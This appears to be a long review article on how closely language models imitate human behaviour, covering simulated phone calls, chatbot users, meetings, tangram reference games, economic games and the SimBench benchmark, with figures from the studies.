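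A model can reproduce one effect of status and miss another. People in charge say "we" more and "I" less than those under them, and the GPT models did better at reproducing this difference. "I", "me" and similar words made up 2.3% of what GPT-4.1's lower-status speakers said and 1.7% of what its higher-status speakers said, while the higher-status speakers used "we" more. GPT-5 showed the same pattern, but two of the small models did not.

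In all six models, a character was also more likely to persuade the other in an argument when it had the higher status. With Llama 3.1 8B, higher-status persuaders succeeded 27% of the time and lower-status ones 21%. This is a difference in behavior that research on people would predict, although another model, GPT-5, judged who had been persuaded.

### Listening, starting and stopping

Some of the most common words in a telephone call are used for purposes that have little to do with their meaning. Listeners say "uh-huh" to show that they are following and don't want to take over. People often say "oh" to show that they have just learned or realised something. They say "okay" to mark a move from one part of the call to the next. Mayor and colleagues call these words coordination markers.

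The recorded speakers said "uh-huh" about once per 100 words. GPT-4 and Claude almost never did unless told to, and even then they used it about an eighth as often as people. They overused "oh" instead. When told to use these markers, Claude began 77% of its turns with "oh".

The models also used the words differently. In the recorded calls, listeners often said only "uh-huh" and let the other person keep talking, whereas in the models' calls "uh-huh" often began a long turn by the listener. The models mostly used "okay" to mean "all right", as in "that's perfectly okay", and seldom to move the call along.

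Any one of the models' openings could pass as human, but the whole set could not, because it varied less than the recorded openings. Fewer than 30% of the recorded openings included "how are you", while nearly all of the models' did. "Nice to meet you" appeared in 23% of recorded openings and in more than 80% of those by GPT-4 and Claude when they had fuller instructions. But those instructions asked for greetings, small talk and pleasure at meeting, so the models were partly following instructions. Without them, GPT-4's callers said hello, asked how the other was and went straight to the topic.

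The recorded callers also had more to talk about before the assigned topic, because they worked for the same company, Texas Instruments, and some discovered that they knew each other. They took 12 turns on average to reach the topic, compared with 4 to 10 for the models. The human figures for openings come from only 52 calls, which the researchers found by searching the transcripts for words such as "hello", so these calls may not represent Switchboard as a whole.

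People often exchange "okay"s before ending a call, which lets each check that the other is ready without saying so. The word appeared in 83% of recorded closings and almost none of the models'. The models' callers were far more effusive about how much they had enjoyed talking. They also sometimes made an actual appointment to talk again, where people might say "talk to you later" out of politeness. Many of GPT-4's calls with the basic prompt had no closing, though the prompt asked for 50 turns and warned against ending too early.

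### What readers noticed

Mayor and colleagues then showed the transcripts to people recruited online and asked whether humans or bots had produced them. Readers could hardly tell from four turns, judging 44% of recorded snippets and 38% of model-written ones to be human, a difference that could be due to chance. They judged the openings of recorded conversations to be human only 29% of the time.

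Readers saw excerpts of at least 400 words and were offered a £1 bonus for a correct answer. They judged 64% of the recorded calls and 29% of the model-written ones to be human. If there had been equal numbers of each, they would have been right about 68% of the time. Some habits, such as starting turn after turn with "oh", are noticeable only over a longer stretch of conversation.

The calls that measured closest to people's did worst with readers. Vicuna and Wayfarer had nearly human turn lengths and similarity scores, but readers called their long excerpts human only 18% and 16% of the time. Claude's calls without the marker instruction had the longest turns, and their long excerpts were called human 48% of the time. One reason may be that the excerpts had similar numbers of words, not turns. At the average turn lengths for the main part of a call, 400 words hold about 24 of Vicuna's turns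 but only five of Claude's, so readers have far fewer chances to notice a pattern in Claude's. Each percentage also rests on only four or five conversations, so one unusual conversation could change it substantially.

### Were the models asked for the wrong thing?

An obvious objection is that these models learned mostly from writing, and their developers trained them to chat by text. People on a telephone call speak in real time and talk over each other, and a listener can say "uh-huh" without interrupting. As *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) points out, chatbots wait for the user to finish. A model that writes a call turn by turn doesn't have to deal with sound, time pressure or overlap, so it doesn't need most of the devices that people use to cope with them.

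The objection explains the missing sounds and filler words well, because models can supply them when the task is set up differently. In *DuplexGen* (2026), a model rewrote typed dialogues as speech and used fillers about as often as speakers in Switchboard, though it repeated words less than people do. Maitra, French and von der Wense (2025), in *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction*, gave two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, 30 lines of a real Switchboard call and had them write the next one. Acknowledgements such as "uh-huh" made up about 14% of Llama 2's lines and 12% of Mistral's, compared with 12% of the human lines.

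In the same experiment, the models still used their other turns differently from people. Around 36% of the models' lines gave an opinion and 28% asked a yes-or-no question, compared with 24% and 18% for people. Real speech in the prompt had helped the models sound like listeners, but they pushed the conversation forward more than the callers had. The study was small and used a classifier to label the lines, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the differences.

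Adding acknowledgements can also make a conversation seem more natural than a real one. *Spoken DialogSum* (2025) is a set of written dialogues that a model made more speech-like, with added acknowledgements. GPT-4o-mini rated them 4.81 on average for sounding like natural speech, compared with 4.25 for real Switchboard calls. The ratings reflect GPT-4o-mini's standard for natural speech, and a simulator tuned for a high score would become less like the recorded calls.

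Mayor and colleagues doubt that more instructions could fix everything they found, and point out that recorded speech is scarce as training data. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people*, Lucas Bietti, one of the researchers, expects better models to narrow the gap but not close it. The study can't show whether he is right, because the models it tested are now old. It would be more useful to check whether the same differences appear in typed conversations, where the scarcity of recorded speech doesn't matter.

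### A model in the user's place

Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Real or Robotic?*, used WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They gave a model the user's first message and the chatbot's answer, then had it write the user's next message or indicate that the user would stop, which they could compare with what the user had done. Most of the models date from the paper's first version (2024), and all nine in the main experiment were open-weight.

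The researchers first tested nine models and 46 prompts on 2,000 conversations, then ran three of the models on 100,000 conversations. They compared the models' messages with the real users' on 21 measures of wording, grammar, meaning and style. For most of these measures, they calculated a correlation, which is high if the model writes long, polite or badly spelled messages in the same conversations where the real users did. The correlations were low, typically between 0.1 and 0.2. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better.

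Like Pagan and colleagues' similarity scores, these numbers mean little without a human comparison, so twelve of the researchers tried the same task. They matched the real users' grammar better than the models did, but were no better on wording, meaning or style. This suggests that much of the models' error comes from the difficulty of the task.

Some of the models' messages were still unlike anything a user would type. After a chatbot explained a probability calculation about blood pressure, one simulated user wrote, "I feel a sense of wonder at the intricacies of the human experience."

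The models came closest to users who wrote long, polite messages with few typos, which is how the models write, and were worse at imitating users who were rude or made many typos. A set of simulated users would therefore underrepresent the people who write least like a chatbot. The models also did better when the user had asked for a story than when the user wanted help with programming. Seeing more of a user's writing didn't help, since the models were no better at predicting the eleventh message than the third.

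The models failed most clearly at ending conversations when people did. In the 2,000 conversations, 62% of users wrote nothing after the chatbot's first answer, while the models continued between 87% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. The models were about as likely to stop when the real user had continued as when the user had left, so they not only stopped too rarely but also failed to predict when people would stop.

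The nine models' predictions had F1 scores between 0.02 and 0.21, compared with 0.60 for the human annotators and 0.55 for a coin toss. F1 understates the annotators' skill here. Because most conversations ended, a rule that always predicted an ending would score about 0.77 without telling apart the conversations that ended and those that continued. The annotators predicted endings more often when the user had left, which is better evidence than their F1 score that they understood something the models missed.

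Telling the model that the user might not respond was the only prompt feature that helped, and the average score with it was still 0.11. Base models scored somewhat higher than their instruction-tuned versions, though with wide margins of error. Assistant training may partly explain this, since assistants are expected to answer every message.

Deciding to end a conversation is behavior, so changing the spelling or tone would not correct this fault. The conversations were also typed from the start. A simulated customer who never leaves would make a poor service look better than it is.

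### Evasion, misunderstanding and disagreement

People in real meetings give vague answers, wander off the subject and misunderstand each other. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, tested whether language models reproduce these behaviours. They took 300 extracts from business, academic and government meetings and from debates. A model read a summary of the earlier conversation and 30 turns from the transcript, then wrote the next 30 turns for all the speakers. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, counted the turns that showed each of ten behaviours.

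The table gives the average number of such turns per 30-turn continuation. GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time, first with a simple request for a human-like conversation and then after fine-tuning on real meetings and debates.

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Evasive answers | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Going off topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
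| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Interruption | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Factual error | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Persistent disagreement | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The participants in conversations written by GPT-4.1 always understood each other and answered the question. Fine-tuning restored some of the missing behaviour but made the model repeat itself more than five times as often as people do. In one meeting, the participants did little but take turns agreeing with each other, saying "Exactly", "That's right" and "Alright".

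The counts for people are less certain than they look. In a sample that five human annotators also checked, o4-mini found unclear intent in 42 turns, while the annotators found it in about 10 on average. It also found more evasive answers than they did, but only about a third of the interruptions. The true gap in unclear intent may be much smaller than in the table, and the gap in interruptions larger. The annotators hardly agreed on what counted as a misunderstanding.

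The researchers described the ten behaviours to the models and told them to include these about as often as people had earlier in the conversation, but the instructions gave them little control. On a ten-point scale for consistency, real conversations scored 5.2. With the instructions, GPT-4.1 fell from 8.2 to 1.3 and Claude Opus 4 from 9.8 to 1.5, so their participants became far less consistent than real ones. GPT-5.1 fell to 4.6, close to the human score, but only because its participants misunderstood each other far too often. When GPT-4.1 wrote all 30 turns at once, the instructions had almost no effect.

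The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 5.3, almost exactly the human score, even though it often repeated itself. A model can therefore match people's overall score, or reach a 50% win rate, while behaving differently from them.

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, found that models were similarly agreeable in typed chat. They had eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek play characters in chatrooms and compared the results with conversations between paid online workers. The models used fewer words of disagreement and negation than the workers, and their tone was more positive. Each message was also closer in meaning to the one before, and whatever came up first tended to dominate the rest of the conversation. With Llama 3.1 8B, the tone became more positive as the chatroom grew from five participants to 32.

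Bian and colleagues call this a "Utopian illusion" and suggest that training contributes to it. In two collections of rated answers that developers use to train assistants, the higher-rated answers were more positive and stayed closer to the question. This pattern fits the results but doesn't prove that training caused them. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which were trained to reason before answering, were less positive than the other models, and o3's tone did not differ significantly from that of people in one of the two human collections.

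The human conversations are a limited standard because they were between strangers who made small talk for pay or discussed articles they had been given, not between people arguing at work or at home. Such chats are probably more polite than most, yet the models were even more positive. Some of that gap may arise because the models' topics included debate questions and their characters differed from the human speakers.

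Models don't avoid conflict in every setting. In one series of public debates, Kamoi and colleagues counted 0.34 turns of persistent disagreement per continuation for people and 1.40 for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 disagreed too little when it played the user in 25 long conversations with a chatbot. Real users kept rejecting what the chatbot said 0.92 times per continuation, compared with 0.20 for simulated users. GPT-4.1 seems to have followed a stereotype of each setting too closely, in which debaters never give way and users rarely object. Telling it to disagree more would have made its simulated users more realistic but increased the error in the debates.

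## People and models working out shared names for things

A reference game shows whether two speakers understood each other, which transcripts of calls and meetings seldom do. One player, the director, describes a picture that has no obvious name, and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out from a set of similar ones. The players go through the same pictures several times, and pairs of people usually settle on short names for them.

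In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5 play this game in pairs. Two people did well together, as did two copies of GPT-5, but a person paired with GPT-5 did much worse. The gap remained even when a prompt made GPT-5's messages as short as people's.

### How people arrive at a name

The pictures are usually tangrams, silhouettes made by arranging the same seven simple shapes. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had eight pairs of students sit with a screen between the partners. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put 12 tangrams in the right order. Each pair did this six times with the same figures. Directors used 41 words per figure the first time and 8 the last.

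The director's descriptions usually get shorter with repetition, as in this invented example. The director first says, "It looks like a man kneeling to tie his shoe, with a square head and one leg stretched out behind him." The next time, the director says "the man kneeling to tie his shoe", then "man tying his shoe", and finally "shoe man". A stranger would struggle to find the figure from "shoe man", but the matcher has no trouble.

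The psychologist Herbert Clark explains this by common ground, the information that people in a conversation believe they share. On his account, the two players work out each description together. The director offers one, and the matcher accepts it, asks for more detail or suggests another. They move on once both believe the matcher has understood. The description they accepted is then part of their common ground, so the director can say less next time.

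Common ground takes more than having the same information. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) replaced the matcher after six rounds. Directors had got down to about 8 words per figure by then, but they used 30 with a newcomer who had heard none of the earlier rounds. The first round with a new matcher took 70 seconds if that person had sat silently beside the director and 128 seconds if they had watched by video from another room, although both had seen and heard the same things. Directors were apparently less sure of what the person in the other room had taken in.

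### Two people, two models, or one of each

Jones and colleagues used grids of ten tangrams that looked like human figures. The director typed a description, and the matcher picked a figure without replying. Both then saw whether the choice was right. They played 50 rounds in five blocks, swapping roles every round, and each figure came up five times.

The researchers ran GPT-5 in October 2025 with reasoning effort set to low, and gave it the same instructions as the human players, plus notes on formatting. The results cover 109 students, who weren't told whether their partner was a person. Jones and colleagues don't say how many pairs of each kind there were.

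They measured accuracy, the length of descriptions, and how much wording a pair reused from one block to the next. If A and B are the sets of words in a pair's descriptions of the same figure in two consecutive blocks, the overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of words in both descriptions divided by the number in either. The table shows how each measure changed during the game. Guessing would give an accuracy of 10%.

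| Pair | Accuracy | Words per description | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout, about twice the human figure at the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

The two copies of GPT-5 started badly but learned from playing and were almost perfect by the fourth block. However, they hardly shortened their descriptions, and they used far fewer analogies for the figures than people did. GPT-5-mini classed 68% of the descriptions in human pairs as analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% in GPT-5 pairs. Most of the other GPT-5 descriptions were of shapes and angles or mixed the two approaches.

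The overlap score understates how consistent people were. A director who shortens "man tying his shoe" to "shoe man" scores only 0.5, despite adding no new words. GPT-5 kept its descriptions long, so its score wasn't lowered in this way.

In the mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't take up. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other. Other directors reused more of an earlier description if it had worked, but GPT-5 did not do so to a significant degree when its matcher was a person.

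### Making GPT-5's messages more human

In the second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. One instruction read, "SERIOUSLY—in later rounds just 1-2 words". They tested the prompt in games between copies of GPT-5 and revised it until the descriptions looked human and shrank at about the human rate. The experiment compared 32 pairs of people with 39 people who played with the original GPT-5 and 39 who played with the version given the new "humanlike" prompt.

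With the new prompt, message length reached the human level. Analogies became the most common kind of description, at 53%, and GPT-5 reused more of its wording after a success. Accuracy was higher than with the original prompt but still well below that of human pairs. Overlap did not improve significantly and also stayed below the human level. Players rated the new version as more helpful and adaptable than the old one, but less so than a human partner.

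The new prompt also made GPT-5 much harder to recognise as an AI. After the game, 59% of its partners thought it was human, compared with 12% for the original version and 84% for real people. With only 39 players, 59% is not significantly different from guessing, but it is significantly below the figure for real people.

A persona prompt can help a model pass a Turing test, but in a reference game the matcher also has to understand what the model means. If the model calls a figure "shoe man" and the matcher sees a bird in it, the matcher will pick the wrong figure, however human the name sounds. Many players believed that GPT-5 was human, yet they made more mistakes with it than pairs of people did.

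Accuracy measures whether the names work for the two players using them, but high accuracy alone doesn't make a model humanlike. Two copies of GPT-5 were more accurate than the human pairs, using descriptions of more than fifty words that few people would bother to type.

### Do the players see the figures in the same way?

Jones and colleagues argue that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures to agree on names for them. Two people have this, as do two copies of a model with the same training and prompt, but a person and a model may not. Their main evidence is that GPT-5 with the humanlike prompt did very well with a copy of itself, using short names and reusing them consistently, so it could evidently do everything the game required, but not with a person. The inference is reasonable, but the researchers had adjusted the prompt in games of exactly this kind, so we would expect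 good results in them.

If the explanation is right, two different models should also have trouble. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with photographs of baskets. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played together, accuracy fell from 92% to 77% over four rounds. When GPT-5.2 directed Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, and when it directed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from 25% to 8%. When Claude directed, accuracy rose from 33% to 63%. These results fit the explanation, but they come from one or two games per combination. Claude also never played with another Claude, so its low scores may only mean that it was bad at recognising baskets.

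Two copies of a model might also use the same words without having agreed on anything. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested this by comparing descriptions of the same tangram from different games as if the players had been partners. Among people, real partners were far more likely than these artificial ones to share wording. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording whether the partners were real or artificial. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, so some shared wording was almost inevitable. Long turns may also have inflated the models' alignment in the scripted telephone calls.

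The high overlap between copies of GPT-5 is therefore poor evidence that they had agreed on names, and their rise from 56% to 99% accuracy is better evidence. Wang and colleagues' comparison would be more informative if it used the short names that the humanlike prompt produces. If unrelated pairs of copies all arrive at "leaping dancer", the name is the model's default, but if each pair arrives at a different name, the partners must have worked it out between them.

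### Could GPT-5 just be bad at seeing tangrams?

Some AI systems are much worse than people at identifying tangrams from descriptions. In *TRACE*, Bingham (2026) gave six models that match text to images a person's first description of a tangram. The models picked the right tangram from 12 options between 15% and 39% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for people. These were not chat models, but chat models have also done badly. In *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*, five chat models each played with a copy of themselves. Their accuracy stayed between 10% and 30% over six rounds, while people's rose from 78% to 96%.

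GPT-5 reached 99% with a copy of itself, which suggests that it sees the figures fairly well. But two copies could also succeed by misreading a figure in the same way, and a person wouldn't share their mistake. In that case, poor vision would be one reason people and models interpret the figures differently, rather than a separate explanation.

A model can also learn a name without seeing why it fits. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025), four openly available models acted as matchers for descriptions from human games. Without the earlier rounds, they were barely better than chance. They reached about 80% when given the earlier rounds with the correct answers, but only 30 to 50% when given rounds from other games. GPT-5 had a similar record of its own game, so poor vision alone doesn't easily explain why the mixed pairs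 were still failing in the fifth block. The four models had an easier job, though, because the people in the transcripts had already settled on the names.

Leading models had trouble forming short conventions even in the two text-only tasks in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, by Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), so vision is not the only obstacle to shortening. Testing whether vision explains the remaining gap in accuracy would require mixed pairs to play a text-only game with the humanlike prompt. If they did as well as two people, the pictures probably caused the gap.

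### Prompting and practice

Prompts have a large effect on how models play. Jones and Zeng's groups had reached different conclusions about whether two copies of a model can coordinate as people do, so members of both ran a joint follow-up. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) had copies of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 play 40 games with baskets. When told to be concise but informative, the models averaged 1,251 and 710 words per round, respectively. When required to use one or two words in later rounds, they used 63% and 76% fewer words. By the last round, GPT-5.5 used under three words per basket, with 97.5% accuracy. The two prompts differed in other ways too, but even the newer model evidently didn't become this brief without being told to.

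The follow-up had no human players, so it can't show whether a better prompt would help mixed pairs. The humanlike prompt may have caused some of their errors. Clark's directors shortened a description after the matcher had accepted it, while GPT-5 was told to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Zeng and colleagues warn that shortening too early can hurt when partners see an object differently. Researchers could develop a prompt in games with people, telling the model to keep a description until it works and to adopt any name its partner proposes. If accuracy then reached the human level, the original instructions would have been at fault.

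Jones and colleagues also give only a combined figure for the two roles, so we can't tell whether the problem lies in directing or in following directions. In the first basket study, the results differed by role. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy fell steeply, partly because it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started low and didn't improve.

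The mixed pairs may also have needed more time. In the first experiment, they gained about four percentage points per block, roughly as fast as two people, but they started much lower. At that rate, they would need about six more blocks to reach 93%. A longer game would show whether they continue to improve or level off.

Training can replace some of that practice. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter Google model in simulated games, rewarding the shortest description that the matcher understood. When the model then played as director with people, its descriptions of tangrams became 29% shorter over the game and its success rate rose by 27%. A model can learn to form conventions with people, at least when it is the director and there are only four pictures to choose from.

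However, the model could not give the tangrams distinct descriptions until the researchers had tuned its vision on descriptions written by people. This may have taught it to see the figures as people do, an ability that Jones and colleagues think GPT-5 lacks. To test this, researchers could tune another copy on descriptions written by a model, then give both copies the same training. If the second copy did well with other models but badly with people, Jones and colleagues' explanation would have much stronger support.

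## Choices in economic games, surveys and dilemmas

Economic games and questionnaires leave out writing style almost entirely, because a player who only types a sum of money or presses one of two keys can't use slang, typos or a friendly tone. Researchers already have large collections of people's answers, so they can check whether a model's usual choice is common among people and whether its choices vary as much as people's do.

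### A Turing test for choices

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, ran the first well-known test of this kind, which the journal PNAS published in 2024. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play six games:

- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say.
- In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the split, as in the earlier example of the two-dollar offer.
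- In the trust game, an investor passes some money to a banker, the amount triples, and the banker decides how much to send back.
- In the public goods game, four players contribute to a pot, and each receives half of the total.
- In the bomb game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open. Each pays a reward, but the player loses everything if one of them contains the bomb.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, for five rounds. They earn most together if both cooperate, but each can earn more by defecting.

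Some games have two roles, so there were eight roles in all. Each model played each role 30 times in separate sessions, for imaginary money, and also took a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. The researchers compared the results with records from 108,314 people in more than 50 countries. Of these, 88,595 had played the games, most of them students, and 19,719 had taken the questionnaire.

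On the questionnaire, GPT-4 was fairly close to the middle on all five traits. It scored higher than 63% of people on conscientiousness and higher than 32% on agreeableness, with the other traits in between. GPT-3.5 was similar except on openness, where it scored higher than only 5% of people.

For the games, Mei and colleagues replaced the human judge with a calculation. They drew one of the model's choices and one person's choice at random, then checked which was more common among people. The model won if its choice was more common, tied if the two were equally common, and lost otherwise. They repeated this 10,000 times, and compared people with other people in the same way.

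| Player compared with a random person | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person, all roles | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4, all roles | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5, all roles | 30.0% | 24.7% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4, offering a split in the ultimatum game | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4, investing in the trust game | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4, prisoner's dilemma | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% |

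GPT-4 passed and GPT-3.5 failed. Mei and colleagues describe GPT-4 as statistically indistinguishable from a random human, but on average it did better than one. Scoring higher than humans is evidence of a difference from them, as with GPT-4.5's 73% in the three-party test.

The choices did differ. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma 92% of the time, compared with 45% for people. Many people gave nothing in the dictator game, and neither model ever did. To summarise these differences, the researchers supposed that a player tries to maximise

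b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

and looked for the value of b that best fitted the choices. It was 0.5 for both models, meaning that they acted as if they cared equally about both players' earnings, and 0.6 for people. No single value predicted people's choices well, because they varied so much more.

GPT-4 showed this generosity even though it had described itself in a questionnaire as less agreeable than most people describe themselves. Mei and colleagues point out that agreeableness is not the same as a tendency to cooperate. Even so, observing how a model plays is a much better guide to its behavior than asking it to describe its own character.

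A persona prompt can change what a model chooses as well as how it writes. As the second player in the ultimatum game, GPT-4 most often said it would accept as little as $1 out of $100, which fewer than a fifth of people would accept. It usually demanded $50 when told to act as a legislator, but settled for $1 when told to act as a mathematician.

### Why the most common choice never loses

Suppose that half of people give away half their money, 30% give nothing and 20% give a quarter. Under Mei and colleagues' rule, a machine that always gives half ties with the people who do the same and beats everyone else, so it wins 50% of comparisons and loses none. A machine that copied people perfectly, giving each amount in the same proportions as they do, would score worse, with 31% wins, 38% ties and 31% losses.

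The total variation distance, D, between people and the machine that always gives half is 0.5. A judge who knew how the machine played could be right 75% of the time by attributing every gift of half to the machine and every other gift to a person.

More generally, suppose a machine always makes the most common choice, which a share m of people make. The machine wins 1 − m of the comparisons, and D is also 1 − m, so the machine wins more often when more people choose differently from it.

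GPT-4 was a machine of this kind in one role, as proposer in the ultimatum game, where it offered an equal split every time, as about a third of people did. It never lost, but D was about 0.66, enough for an informed judge to be right 83% of the time. The prisoner's dilemma shows the same fault. GPT-4 lost half of its comparisons there because it cooperated so much, and its distance from people was 0.47. A machine that always defected would be almost as far from people, at 0.45, but would never lose, because slightly more than half of people defect.

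Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a machine that always made the most common choice would lose every time to a judge who knew its habits, but they say Turing's interrogator has no such knowledge. This is a reasonable reading of Turing's game, at least for an interrogator who sees the machine once. An interrogator who played several rounds could notice the habit.

Mei and colleagues defend GPT-4's narrow range of answers. The human records mostly contain one choice per person, so their spread comes from differences between people, while GPT-4's 30 answers are more like those of one person asked 30 times. That would make GPT-4 a plausible individual, but 30 runs of it still couldn't represent 30 people. The researchers do worry about a loss of diversity when one chatbot deals with huge numbers of users.

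### A less famous game

The games in that study are classics, so a model may have read about how people play them. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) uses a much less well-known game from 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they asked for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

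The safe request is 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The request therefore roughly indicates how many steps ahead a player has thought. The typical person asks for 17, which is three steps.

Gao and colleagues ran eight models from early 2024 or earlier, 1,000 times each, and compared them with the 108 people in the original experiment. Most of the models chose 19 or 20, but GPT-3.5's requests covered the whole range and varied more than people's did. All eight distributions differed significantly from the human one, and the larger models were not reliably closer to it.

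Some models' explanations showed that they had misread the rules. Two versions of Claude 3 described the bonus as going to the player who asked for one more than the other player. One of them also gave fairness to its opponent as its reason for choosing high numbers, although a high request does not guarantee the opponent more.

The researchers then tried most of the usual ways to make the models answer more like people. Telling the models to reason step by step or giving them the age, sex, income and other details of 143 real people rarely helped. Changing the language of the prompt from English to Chinese changed how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played, though the rules were the same. When the models saw three sample answers, they mostly copied those answers. Letting GPT-4 consult the original paper brought its answers closer to the human distribution, but they still differed.

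Only a fine-tuned GPT-4o matched people, in that a statistical test found no significant difference. It was trained on the choices and reasons from the original experiment, so it was reproducing the results it was tested against. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and did not test whether the model had learned anything that would carry over to another game.

They also asked the models to recite the instructions of the shekel game and of the beauty contest, a famous game that tests the same kind of reasoning. The models recited the beauty contest's instructions correctly in 75 to 100% of attempts and the shekel game's almost never. In earlier studies of the beauty contest, models had reasoned at least as many steps ahead as people. Memory could explain why they did so much worse in the shekel game. It may also have helped GPT-4 in Mei and colleagues' games, though nobody has shown this. Current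 models would probably not misread the shekel game's rules. They have also had more chance to read about the game, so it is a less useful test than it was in 2024.

### How much players vary over time

In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet act as sellers in 60 rounds of an auction, which gave them many chances to change course. In each round, the seller sets a minimum price between 0 and 100. If the highest bid reaches it, the buyer pays the second-highest bid or the minimum price, whichever is greater. Otherwise there is no sale. They created 40 sellers from each model, gave each one the background of a real participant, and compared them with 40 people.

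The models earned slightly more than people but chose from a much narrower range of prices. The standard deviation of the minimum prices, a measure of their spread, was 23 for people and between 8 and 12 for the models. Feng and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the prices, which is higher when a player uses more prices and uses them more evenly. People's entropy was 5.1 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among 34 prices. The entropy of the two Claude models was equivalent to choosing evenly among about eight prices, and GPT-4o's to fewer than three.

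People and models also reacted differently to competition. All of them set a higher minimum price with four bidders than with one. Beyond four, the models' prices stayed between 20 and 26, while people's kept rising and reached nearly 40 with ten bidders. Economists regard these increases as a mistake, but a simulation meant to predict what sellers do has to reproduce them.

Feng and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1, the obvious way to make the models' prices more varied, and found no real change. Telling the models to seek risk raised their prices, but they still varied less than people's.

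Showing the models human data helped more. Each simulated seller received the first 30 rounds of one person's record, with instructions to continue in the same way. To compare the model's later prices with that person's, the researchers calculated the share of each one's choices at or below every price and took the largest difference. This gap fell from 0.62 to 0.31, and the entropy of a typical simulated seller's choices roughly doubled, though most people still varied more. In a second task, where players decided how many newspapers to order before knowing how many they would sell, the models again stayed close to the most profitable quantity and people did not.

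These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Later ones may vary even less, since *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) identifies a line of research in which more capable models are more deterministic. A model that is better at finding the best price may try other prices less often, unless it is told to play like a person.

### Opinions and choices

A study of one game can't show whether a model imitates people well in general. SimBench, a benchmark that Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, published in October 2025, combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions. They include opinion surveys, personality tests, gambles and moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a train from five people towards two. For each question, a model has to predict how a whole group of people divided. If P is the human distribution, Q is the model's prediction and U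 gives every answer the same share, the score is

100 × (1 − D(P, Q) / D(P, U))

where D is the total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100, and spreading the answers evenly scores 0. (To avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, the researchers replaced the lower distance with its average over the whole dataset.) The machine that always gives half its money would do terribly here. Its distance from people is 0.5, while that of an even spread over the three gifts is 0.17, so the formula gives it −200.

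Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8, which means its answers were about 40% of the way from an even spread across the options to the human answers. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better within each family, but longer reasoning made almost no difference. None of the 45 is among the leading models of late 2026, so 40.8 is not the current limit.

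The leading models predicted people's answers most accurately on surveys of opinions and attitudes, and less accurately when people had to choose an action, as in gambles and moral dilemmas. Hu and colleagues call this a "value-action gap". SimBench did not test whether a model says one thing and does another, although the name suggests that one does. The surveys and the dilemmas had different participants and different questions, and even the choices were hypothetical.

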